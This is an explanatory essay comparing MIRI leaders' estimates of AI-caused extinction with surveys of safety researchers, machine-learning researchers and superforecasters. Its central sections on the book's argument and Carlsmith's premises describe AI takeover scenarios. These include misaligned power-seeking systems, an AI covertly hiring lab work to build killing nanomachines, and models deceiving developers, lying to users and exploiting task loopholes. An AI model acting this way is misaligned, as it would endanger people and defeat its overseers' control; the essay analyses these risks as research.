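# MIRI's estimates of AI catastrophe compared with those of other experts and forecasters

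## Who is being compared, and what is each group asked to estimate?

People who build artificial intelligence (AI), study it or forecast its effects disagree widely about how likely it is to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Their estimates range from far below 1% to near certainty unless governments stop the technology. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Some of the highest come from the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It is hard to judge from the numbers alone how much MIRI's leaders disagree with everyone else, because the groups have rarely answered the same question.

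### MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to reject that assumption, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of ensuring that an AI more capable than any human acts in accordance with human values. MIRI describes itself as the first organisation to work on this as a technical problem. Its researchers concentrated on mathematical foundations from 2013 and added a programme with more engineering in 2017. Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote in December 2020 that the 2017 programme had "largely failed".

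MIRI then turned to public advocacy in 2023. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive that year, wrote in a strategy update that the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time to prevent extinction, and that MIRI would now probably rank policy and communications above research. MIRI says it aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By the end of 2025, it had a communications team of about seven and a governance team drafting an international agreement, and it still supported a small amount of alignment research (MIRI, 2025). In November 2026, it launched an advertising campaign, with plans for cinema screenings, according to the forum user rcc (2026) in *rcc's Shortform*.

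MIRI says its leaders had lost hope in their research by 2020, about three years before they took their case to the public. This order of events is a reason to doubt that the public campaign produces their high estimates.

Soares is now MIRI's president and Yudkowsky chairs its board, a title MIRI gave him to reflect how much his views influence its strategy. "MIRI's estimate" refers more to what these two say than to any official figure. Bourgon describes the staff as sharing "a loose set of intuitions", and he included a colleague's dissent from the new strategy in the document announcing it.

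### The groups on the other side

Other AI safety researchers, at universities and at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, are the group closest to MIRI in subject matter. They also study how advanced AI could escape human control and how to prevent it. Their estimates come from small polls and from written reviews of each other's arguments.

Safety staff at AI companies do similar work for the firms that build the systems. One of them, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has publicly given a number. Staff mostly make such statements individually, so it is hard to know how typical they are, and some statements include no number. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before 2030. This is one person's report of his colleagues' beliefs, and "could" is compatible with almost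 any probability above zero.

Published machine-learning researchers are a much larger group, and most of them do not specialise in safety. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. About 15% of those contacted took part. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so between 655 and 1,321 people answered each of the three questions directly about extinction. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents understand AI research but are not known to be unusually good at forecasting.

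Superforecasters are generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments, earned on questions that resolved within months or a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought them together with specialists on nuclear, biological and AI risk in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the set-up. In 2023 FRI followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were a "concerned" group with high estimates of AI risk and a "skeptical" group with low ones.

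Some of the people who ran these surveys have ties to MIRI. Rob Bensinger, who polled safety researchers in 2021, works there. Harlan Stewart, second author of the machine-learning survey, later joined MIRI's communications team, as he mentions in its newsletter. These ties are relevant when a result favors one side, though they don't make the answers wrong.

### What counts as doom, and by when

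In December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking his guests for their p(doom), the probability that AI could lead to "a doomsday scenario". Two guests with the same beliefs about AI could have given quite different numbers if they had different scenarios in mind.

Extinction is the narrowest outcome in common use. Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which also covers a future where people survive but have permanently lost control of it. In 2021 Bensinger asked a still broader question, how likely it was that failures in AI safety would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. Many of his respondents would presumably count it as a disaster if people lived comfortably but were confined to Earth for ever because AI systems had taken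 everything beyond it. Anyone who regards extinction as one way of losing the future's value should give a broader definition the same probability as a narrower one, or a higher one.

The questions also differ in the cause they specify. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about "future AI advances" and others about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". If a terrorist used an obedient AI to kill everyone, that would fit the first wording but not the second. MIRI warns about loss of control, so the second wording is closer to its claim. The XPT totals in FRI's announcement combine AI with nuclear war, engineered diseases and every other cause, so only the XPT's figures for AI alone should be compared with MIRI's.

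The questions also set different deadlines. XPT participants forecast to 2100. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used 2070 in his 2021 report on AI systems that seek power, and its reviewers, including Soares, gave estimates for the same date. Grace and colleagues asked one set of respondents about the next 100 years and set no date for the others. Someone who sees a 20% chance that AI ever causes a disaster, and thinks half of that risk falls after 2100, would answer 20% to a question without a deadline and 10% to a question about the period up to 2100. The difference is larger for people who expect powerful AI to arrive late and nearly disappears for people who expect it within a few years.

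### Conditional and unconditional estimates

The best-known statement of MIRI's position is conditional. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) with anything like present techniques and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) also predicts catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. Neither statement gives the probability that anyone will build such an AI.

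An unconditional estimate has to include that probability as well. Take an invented case. Anna thinks there is a 60% chance that someone builds superhuman AI by 2100, and a 90% chance of disaster if they do. Leaving aside disasters that need no superhuman AI, her overall estimate is the product of the two:

P(disaster) = P(built) × P(disaster if built) = 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54

Like Anna, Ben sees a 90% chance of disaster if someone builds it, but he expects technical obstacles or a treaty to prevent that, and puts the chance of its being built by 2100 at 10%. His overall estimate is 0.10 × 0.90, or 9%. In a table of p(doom) figures, Anna looks like an alarmist and Ben like a moderate, although they differ only about whether it will be built. Carla is 90% sure that someone will build it and sees a 10% chance of disaster if so. Her overall estimate is also 9%, even though she disagrees with Ben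 about both probabilities.

Soares has recently given an unconditional figure too. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports an interview in which Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* asked him whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans would not be around in ten years. Soares said that was how it looked to him, but that he did not think the outcome was inevitable. This is consistent with the book's near-certainty that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, because Soares may hope that nobody will build it. If we read that near-certainty as 95% (an illustrative figure), an overall estimate above 50% requires only that he put the chance of someone building superintelligence within the decade above about 53%.

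The conditions also vary between studies. In a question about the long-run effects of AI, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence") will exist at some point. MIRI's condition is much more specific because it also specifies the methods used to build the AI. A researcher could fully accept the book's claim and still give a low number in the survey because she expects safer methods to replace the present ones before such machines arrive.

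The main sources of estimates cover the following outcomes and periods. The figures from Soares and Hubinger are individual statements; Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* presents them together.

| Group | Year | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI: Yudkowsky and Soares, in their book | 2025 | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | None |
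| MIRI: Soares, in an interview | 2026 | Humans no longer around | Ten years |
| Safety researchers: Bensinger's poll | 2021 | Future drastically less valuable than it could have been | None |
| Carlsmith and his reviewers | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 |
| Company safety staff: Hubinger, in Mint | 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years |
| Machine-learning researchers: Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None, or 100 years |
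| Superforecasters and experts: XPT | 2022 | Catastrophe and extinction, as separate questions | 2100 |
| Concerned and skeptical groups: FRI's adversarial collaboration | 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 |

### Median and mean

Comparing a group with Yudkowsky or Soares requires summarizing the group's answers as a single number, and the choice of summary can change that number severalfold. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, so a few extreme answers can change it a lot. For example, in the autumn of 2023 most of MIRI's researchers answered a different question, how many years remained until artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that matches humans in all areas. The median was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, partly because one researcher said 52.

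Estimates of catastrophe tend to include many low answers and a few high ones. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the mean for extinction or disempowerment was about three times the median. The median is the better guide to what a typical member of a group believes, but it would not change if every respondent in the top tenth moved to 99%. A group's median can therefore be far below Yudkowsky's estimate even if some members agree with him.

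### Why odds show the gaps better

Percentages are a poor way to compare probabilities near 0% or 100%, and odds are clearer. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 95% is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1. Likewise, 5% is 1 to 19, and 0.38%, the superforecasters' median in the XPT for extinction through AI by 2100, is about 1 to 262.

An estimate of 95% is 90 percentage points above one of 5% and just under 95 points above one of 0.38%, which makes the two lower estimates look close together. But the odds at 95% are 361 times (19 × 19) the odds at 5% and about 5,000 times the odds at 0.38%, so the two lower estimates differ from each other by a factor of about 14 in odds.

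Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, new evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its likelihood if the claim is false. Suppose each new piece of evidence is independent of the others and ten times as likely in a world headed for disaster as in a safe one. Someone who starts at 5% would need between two and three such pieces to reach 95%, while someone who starts at 0.38% would need nearly four.

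The drawback of odds is that they magnify errors in very small probabilities. Had the superforecasters' median been 0.038%, the gap in percentage points would barely have changed, but the factor of 5,000 would have become 50,000. People's estimates are also unreliable in this range. Grace and colleagues cite an FRI finding that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. Their answers were much lower when the researchers first showed them examples of unlikely events expressed as odds. An FRI employee, commenting on the XPT announcement in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect of that size could shrink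 a great deal and still matter.

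## How high are MIRI's estimates, and at which step do they part from others'?

### What people at MIRI have said

Yudkowsky has given the most extreme figure. When he first met a reporter, he put the chance that AI would kill that reporter at 99.5%, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile from September 2025. Taken literally, this leaves a 0.5% chance for every other outcome, including a worldwide ban of the kind MIRI campaigns for and an ordinary death before superintelligence arrives, so the figure makes more sense as an expression of near-certainty than as a calculated estimate. He was just as bleak in a 2022 post quoted by Lawfare, where he wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" and called survival "unattainable".

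Neither statement includes the book's condition that somebody builds superintelligence with something like present methods. That condition matters at least to Soares. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he indicated that he would give humanity much better odds if artificial general intelligence came after 2070. This suggests he thinks people could survive superintelligence with enough time to prepare, but doubts they will get it.

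The same review contains the most detailed estimate from anyone at MIRI. Soares saw an 85% chance that dangerous AI systems become feasible by 2070. If they do, he put a 95% chance on their being much harder to align than to build in a misaligned but tempting form. If that is also true, he saw a 95% chance that the misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe:

0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

He thought 77% was probably a bit too low. That figure leaves a 23% chance of survival, made up of 15 percentage points for futures where nobody can build such systems by 2070 and 8 for futures where somebody can. His estimate of catastrophe if the systems are feasible by then is therefore about 90%.

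Soares has made rougher statements since. RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025) paraphrases him as saying it is a good bet that someone born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. If 90% of children would otherwise finish, the claim requires at least a 47% chance that AI kills the child within about 18 years. That is consistent with the ten-year estimate above 50% from his 2026 interview.

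In odds, Yudkowsky's 99.5% is 199 to 1 and Soares's 77% is a little over 3 to 1. These odds differ by a factor of about 60, roughly the same factor that separates Soares's estimate from Carlsmith's first estimate of 5%. Some of the gap between Yudkowsky and Soares arises because Soares was estimating the risk up to 2070 and Yudkowsky was making a remark to a journalist. The gap is still a good reason not to treat MIRI's estimate as one number.

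MIRI's other staff mostly argue without numbers, at least in its policy documents. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, quote the book's claim, ask what governments should do "if that's the case", and give no probability of their own. They say AI developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, but in explaining why, they claim only that success is "far from guaranteed", which someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 30% could also say. Their policy case doesn't depend on the book's near-certainty, because they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Bourgon gave no percentage in his strategy update either. It is hard to tell from such documents whether the staff would give lower numbers than their leaders, though Bensinger's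 anonymous 2021 poll included some MIRI respondents.

### How the book gets to near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers make modern AI. An automated process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs score well. Nobody writes the system's goals in code. Soares calls the result "grown not crafted", a phrase that also appears in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025). Training selects for behavior, and many different goals could produce the same good behavior during training. The developers therefore end up with a system whose goals they did not choose and cannot read from the weights. Soares compares this with human evolution, in which strong selection for reproduction produced a species that invented condoms.

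The next step in the argument is that most goals a system might acquire are incompatible with human survival. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more energy, materials and computing power, and with nobody able to switch the system off. Futures that humans would like are a small fraction of those such a system might aim for. Scher and colleagues describe two ways this could lead to extinction. The AI might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them building a rival AI, or people might die as a side effect of whatever else it was doing.

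The book's third step is that people would lose a fight against such a system. Soares argues that an attacker of this kind is limited by the quality of its thinking. With an internet connection, it could obtain money anonymously and hire people to do laboratory work without meeting them. He suggests it might then build, for example, a swarm of microscopic machines that spread silently into every human bloodstream and kill everyone at once. He also expects a system's usefulness to jump as its thinking improves. He writes that he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. A system might therefore go quickly from harmless to unbeatable.

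Finally, developers get no second try. Engineers usually learn to make a technology safe by watching early versions fail. Developers can test their alignment methods on AI systems too weak to take over, but the first system strong enough to take over is also the first real test of whether those methods work at that strength. If they fail, nobody is left to fix them. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Soares compares this to computer security, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders overlooked.

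Together these steps explain why MIRI treats doom as the default. On its view, everyone dies if developers just continue as they are. The outcome can be predicted without the details, as an amateur can be sure of losing to the best chess program without knowing which moves it will play. Survival would take something special, such as a method for giving the system the right goals the first time, or a ban that everyone obeys. Soares says that hoping alignment will be easy sounds to him like "maybe my code won't have bugs". He thinks the problem only has to be too hard to solve between the time the first sufficiently capable system exists and the time someone carelessly deploys one, which doesn't require it to be exceptionally hard.

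Critics who expect gradual progress find this last point the least convincing. Carlsmith, replying to the review, expected researchers to have years of work with systems similar enough to the dangerous ones for the lessons to carry over. They would deploy those systems in limited settings, see what went wrong and take away the systems' access when necessary. He thought it misleading to picture people pressing a single red button with almost no idea of what will happen. He was also unimpressed by the comparison with evolution, because nobody was watching natural selection to prevent this kind of divergence, whereas AI developers can look for it and change the training.

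Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, and question whether it has the evidence its title implies. They have an interest in the answer, since by their own account their critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. But the steps above do rest heavily on analogies. Scher and colleagues also observe that current models lie to their users, exploit loopholes in their tasks, and can be talked into producing what their developers tried to prevent. These observations are good evidence for the first step, that training is an imprecise way to control what a system does, but much weaker evidence that the same flaws would survive years of deliberate work to remove them or be fatal in a more capable system.

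### Carlsmith's six premises

The disagreement is easier to locate when both sides put numbers on the same steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) provides the steps, for what it calls APS systems. Carlsmith wrote it as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. APS systems are advanced, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they are strategically aware, meaning that they understand well enough what gaining power over people would allow them to do.

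Carlsmith divided the path from here to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true by 2070:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that break one of the premises and still end badly. He did not think the figure was stable. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% with optimistic and pessimistic values for the premises, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, not which premises he had changed his mind about.

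Soares's 77% comes from his review of the report, which used a shorter, three-premise version from the report's appendix. Later in the review, he also gave off-the-cuff probabilities for all six premises, to the nearest five percentage points. Open Philanthropy then funded a project in which superforecasters estimated the same premises for Good Judgment, a forecasting company. They forecast alone at first, then on a shared platform where they could question each other, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports the medians of their final forecasts.

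| Premise, assuming those above it are true | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| Incentives: people have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% | 58% |
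| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5%, later above 10% | Above 77% | 1% |

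The columns aren't perfectly comparable. Soares said he used his own idea of which AI systems are worth worrying about, roughly those able to think long and deeply enough to reach the most dangerous technologies. He suspected this moved some of his disagreement with Carlsmith from one premise to another.

### Where the numbers part

Soares's product for the six premises is about 13 times Carlsmith's. Most of the difference comes from two premises. Soares's figure is 2.25 times Carlsmith's for alignment difficulty and almost 2.4 times Carlsmith's for disempowerment, which together make a factor of 5.3. The other four premises together make a factor of 2.5. Timelines contribute little. If both had been certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, Carlsmith's estimate would have been about 8% and Soares's, on the same six premises, about 81%.

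Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build an AI system that would never seek power under any circumstances. He was much less sure that it would be hard to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, with people monitoring it and limiting what it can do. He thought training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many failures before deployment, unless the system was actively deceiving its developers, which he considered possible but fairly specific behavior. Soares doubted that developers would act on what the tests revealed. In one of his scenarios, an AI draws up plans to kill everyone. The company retrains it until the plans stop appearing, then deploys it despite protests from safety researchers that the training has only hidden the problem. Carlsmith replied that the head of an AI company who literally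 saw such a plan would react much more strongly, though he found it easier to imagine companies ignoring subtler signs.

So on both this step and disempowerment, the two disagree as much about how people will act as about what AI will do. Both men discuss "warning shots", failures serious enough to frighten everyone but not to end civilization. Soares expects few of them, because he thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage will usually be able to kill everyone as well. He also expects people to waste any they get. He calls the coronavirus pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics, and he predicted that governments would still not stop gain-of-function research, experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous. Only a handful of academics support that work, whereas very large businesses support AI.

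Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling. He pointed to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, far smaller disasters that still turned some countries against nuclear power. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, he expected research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centers. Soares conceded that this might be enough to change people's minds, but thought it very unlikely that an AI would be able to kill 50 million people and no more. Carlsmith said he had been considering raising his own estimate for disempowerment, because a world with a trillion-dollar AI disaster may well be one where the AI can go further.

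The superforecasters disagree with Soares mainly about the later steps. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three, which are that people will be able to build powerful AI agents (timelines), that they will have a motive to do so (incentives), and that aligned agents will be much harder to build (alignment difficulty). The combined probability of these three steps is 42% for the superforecasters, 21% for Carlsmith and 77% for Soares. The superforecasters gave about a 10% chance to all three and at least a trillion dollars of damage, which is close to Carlsmith's 14% and far below Soares's 73%. If that happened, they gave only a 5% chance that the damage would grow into permanent disempowerment.

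That last figure is the largest source of disagreement between the superforecasters and MIRI. The product of Soares's estimates is about 330 times theirs. Disempowerment accounts for a factor of 19, high-impact failures for a factor of almost 4, and the judgment that disempowerment would be a catastrophe for a factor of 2.5. The first three premises together account for less than a factor of 2. The superforecasters are so much less worried than Soares largely because they expect people to contain an AI disaster once it has started, while the difficulty of alignment explains rather little of the gap.

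Part of the gap between Soares and the superforecasters comes from a premise that Carlsmith considers substantially a question of philosophy and ethics, and on which he was less inclined to defer to forecasters. The premise is that a permanent loss of human power to AI would count as an existential catastrophe, which he defines roughly as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization. The superforecasters gave this premise only a 40% chance of being true. Without it, the gap is a factor of about 130.

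The superforecasters also answered a question closer to the conditional form of MIRI's claim. Assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that it escapes control and causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Soares gives about a 90% chance of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become feasible by then. Differences in wording can't plausibly explain so large a gap, which remains even when both sides assume that the technology arrives.

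Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters. He had not found their written arguments very persuasive, he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions with such distant deadlines, and he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. But he became more skeptical of his own reasoning. He noted that he would have taken a higher number from them as support for his view, so to be consistent, he had to treat a lower number as evidence against it.

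### Does multiplying premises push the answer down?

Soares believes the format of Carlsmith's argument partly explains its low result, because people like to sound reasonably uncertain and so tend to give each step a probability around 50%. At 50% per step, three steps give a total probability of 12.5% and six give 1.6%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy and gives the example of Nate Silver, a forecaster who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and concluded that Trump was very unlikely to win it.

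The main danger is that people don't raise the later probabilities enough once they have assumed the earlier steps. In an extreme case, six premises each look 50% likely, but all six are true if the world's institutions are hopelessly incompetent and false otherwise. The probability that all six are true is then 50%, but someone who treats them as independent will get 1.6%. Soares suspects that something similar applies to AI. If events follow the first few steps of a story someone wrote in advance, the writer probably understood what was going on, so the rest of the story deserves more confidence than it did at the start.

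Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He gave conditional probabilities, acknowledged that people find it hard to imagine the earlier premises being true, and described his estimate as a lower bound because catastrophe could arrive by other routes. But he still thought the argument should be divided into steps. Some claims do require several things to happen. His example, in reply to Soares, is the prediction that on next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. In comments on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he also argued that leaving a claim undivided can conceal how many things have to be true at once. He thinks a reasonable person can have largely unrelated doubts about whether powerful AI will arrive, whether it will be difficult to align, and whether humanity will fail to cope.

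Carlsmith's three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, also comes to about 5%. If the number of steps were driving the result, the shorter chain should have given a higher answer. The match is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because he had already settled on the six numbers and had tried to keep the two versions consistent. He said himself that the exercise probably did little to remove the bias.

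The superforecasters provide a better test. Their medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but when asked for the overall probability they said 1%. Soares predicts a difference in this direction, though some of it may come from combining medians, because the product of a group's median answers need not equal the median of its members' products. Even if the whole difference is due to the multiplication, the bias is a factor of five, and correcting for it leaves the superforecasters at 1%, against Soares's 77%. His own estimate fell only from 77% with three premises to 69% with six, because he gave almost every step a probability of at least 90%.

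The objection can also raise Carlsmith's estimate only so far. He put the chance that APS systems become feasible by 2070 at 65%, so even if he became certain of every later premise, the argument would yield only 65%. Reaching Soares's figure requires a different forecast of when the technology arrives and far more pessimistic views about alignment and how people will respond. Soares could reply that working through a list of premises pulls even a direct estimate toward the middle, so the superforecasters' 1% is still too low for the same reason. But 5% for disempowerment isn't close to the middle, and anyone who gives that figure has a definite view that people would probably regain control.

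Soares has a further complaint, and it is the more interesting one. Carlsmith's format makes catastrophe depend on six things going wrong and lets humanity survive if any one of them doesn't. Soares would like to see survival treated in the same way. As an illustration, and with numbers that he says are not his own, he supposes that humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% ends up with:

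0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.225

These numbers give a 22.5% chance of survival, although each seems moderate or even hopeful. Whichever outcome requires more conditions will look unlikely.

Carlsmith answered that everything in this version depends on whether humanity really needs all three. A not very competent research community might still solve an easy alignment problem, and people might survive even if powerful AI came within twenty years. His reply can be put into a formula:

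P(survival) = P(all three) + P(not all three) × P(survival without all three)

This assumes, for simplicity, that meeting all three conditions guarantees survival. If missing any one of them is always fatal, the chance of survival is 22.5%. If humanity has an even chance of surviving without all three, the figure is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5, or 61%. The conditions are the same in both cases, so they can't justify the pessimism by themselves. It depends on the claim that missing any one condition is fatal, which MIRI's opponents deny.

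The main weakness in treating doom as the default is that MIRI's arguments for doing so, the four steps of the book, are each in dispute. Requiring the other side to give a special reason for survival assumes that those steps are right. Skeptics who assume that life will go on as usual unless every step in the case for doom holds have also chosen a default, and they need to argue for it too. A reader who commented under Soares's review made a similar point about confidence. He found MIRI's account of how training goes wrong plausible, but could not see how anyone could be more than 95% confident about systems that nobody yet knew how to build.

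Carlsmith looked for something that might make all the premises true or false together, as Soares's objection requires. He came up with a very fast rise in AI capabilities, general incompetence in how the world is run, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is simply right about most things to do with AI. He also offered Soares an alternative argument with only two premises: that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, and that MIRI is right to expect doom if it does. Someone who gives MIRI a 10% chance of being right, and takes its conditional estimate to be 95%, would put the risk from that possibility alone at 9.5% if the technology arrives. A person who can't judge the technical arguments would have to base the 10% largely on how good MIRI's earlier forecasts were.

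## What do other AI safety researchers and company safety staff say?

Either Soares or Carlsmith might be unusual among professional AI risk researchers. A May 2021 poll allows a broader comparison, because Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked the same questions of MIRI's researchers and researchers elsewhere.

### Bensinger's poll

Bensinger sent the poll to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. They included MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Forty-four people replied, or about 38%.

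He asked two questions about how likely it was that the future would be worth "drastically less" than it could have been. In the research question, the cause was humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research. In the misalignment question, it was AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

For the research question, he told respondents to compare our future with that of a world that makes a huge effort, such as having ten thousand top researchers work on AI safety for the equivalent of 200 years before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Anyone who thinks developers might ignore the results of that research should give a lower probability for this question than for the misalignment question. One respondent answered 20% for the research question and 90% for the misalignment question, explaining that enough technical research was necessary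 but far from sufficient.

The median answer was 20% for the research question and 30% for the misalignment question, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers covered nearly the whole range, with one respondent giving about 2% for both questions and another giving 98% and 96%. The respondent who gave 2% also put the chance that humans ever build AGI at about 94%, so doubts about whether AGI will be built can't explain the low answer.

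On the misalignment question, the five respondents who named MIRI as their employer had a median of 70% and a mean of 80%. Respondents who named any other employer had a median of 26% and a mean of 28%. Among these, OpenAI respondents had a median of 26% and a mean of 21%. When converted to odds, MIRI's median is about 7 times that of the other named employers, and its mean is about 10 times theirs. These gaps are large, but much smaller than the factor of about 60 between Soares's estimate and Carlsmith's original 5%.

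The gap would probably be wider for extinction alone, because respondents who expect people to survive but have little say over what happens would give a high estimate only for Bensinger's broader outcome.

The poll also suggests how much MIRI's staff differ from each other. The five answers had a median of 70%, so at least three of them gave humanity a 30% chance or better of avoiding disaster. For the mean to reach 80%, the top two must have averaged about 95% or more, close to the near-certainty of MIRI's leaders. Bensinger removed the names, so readers can't tell whether Yudkowsky or Soares was among the five.

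Only five respondents gave MIRI as their affiliation, too few to support any claim about MIRI, which had 17 of the 117 recipients. More of its staff may be among the 17 respondents who gave no affiliation, whose mean was 45%. If the rest of that group resembled respondents from other organisations, five or six MIRI employees would be enough to raise the mean that far. But then about 11 of MIRI's 17 recipients would have replied, a much higher rate than for the poll as a whole. No respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation, so the poll can't describe its staff.

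Bensinger expected more agreement with MIRI than he found. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the two university centers would give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to his research question. In the poll, 11 of the 19 qualifying respondents (58%) did. He published the failed prediction with the results and said it cast some doubt on his original claim.

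The respondents' comments suggest that the exact figures shouldn't be given much weight. One person who answered 50% to the misalignment question added that their answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another was unsure whether a wonderful future that could have been far better should count, and tried to give an answer in between. A reader who summarized the poll for other researchers called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and asked people not to cite the poll as evidence that experts predict a 30% chance of doom.

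### Why another survey gave a lower answer

Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed a similar group in August 2020. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. For the next 50 years alone, the median was 5%.

These answers are surprisingly low compared with Bensinger's. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett counted deliberate misuse of AI, wars that AI makes worse, and futures where people survive but permanently fall short of their potential because they use AI poorly. The median answer to Bensinger's misalignment question was three times as high, even though the question left out most of these outcomes.

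The larger share of MIRI employees in Bensinger's survey explains only part of its higher result. Only one of the 43 people who gave an affiliation in the earlier survey worked at MIRI, against 5 of 27 in Bensinger's, but excluding those five would lower Bensinger's mean only from about 40% to 35%. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also invited people from many smaller institutes and left out OpenAI and DeepMind. Leaving out OpenAI can't explain their lower result, because the mean among OpenAI respondents on the misalignment question was only about half that of Bensinger's whole sample.

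The answer format is a more likely explanation. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had respondents choose from a list of probabilities that started at 0.0001%. Fourteen of the options were below 10% and only two were above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger just asked for a number. The wording could also have lowered the answers, because "existential catastrophe" sounds like extinction even when the definition is broader, and some people skip definitions.

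Bensinger also suggested that he might have influenced the answers. His poll grew out of an online discussion in which he had criticized someone for giving a low probability to some AI disasters. Respondents who had followed it knew his views, and some may have shifted toward them. I expect this mattered less than the answer scale and the wording, which everyone saw, because it could have affected only part of the sample. Nobody randomly assigned respondents to one format or the other, so we can't separate these effects.

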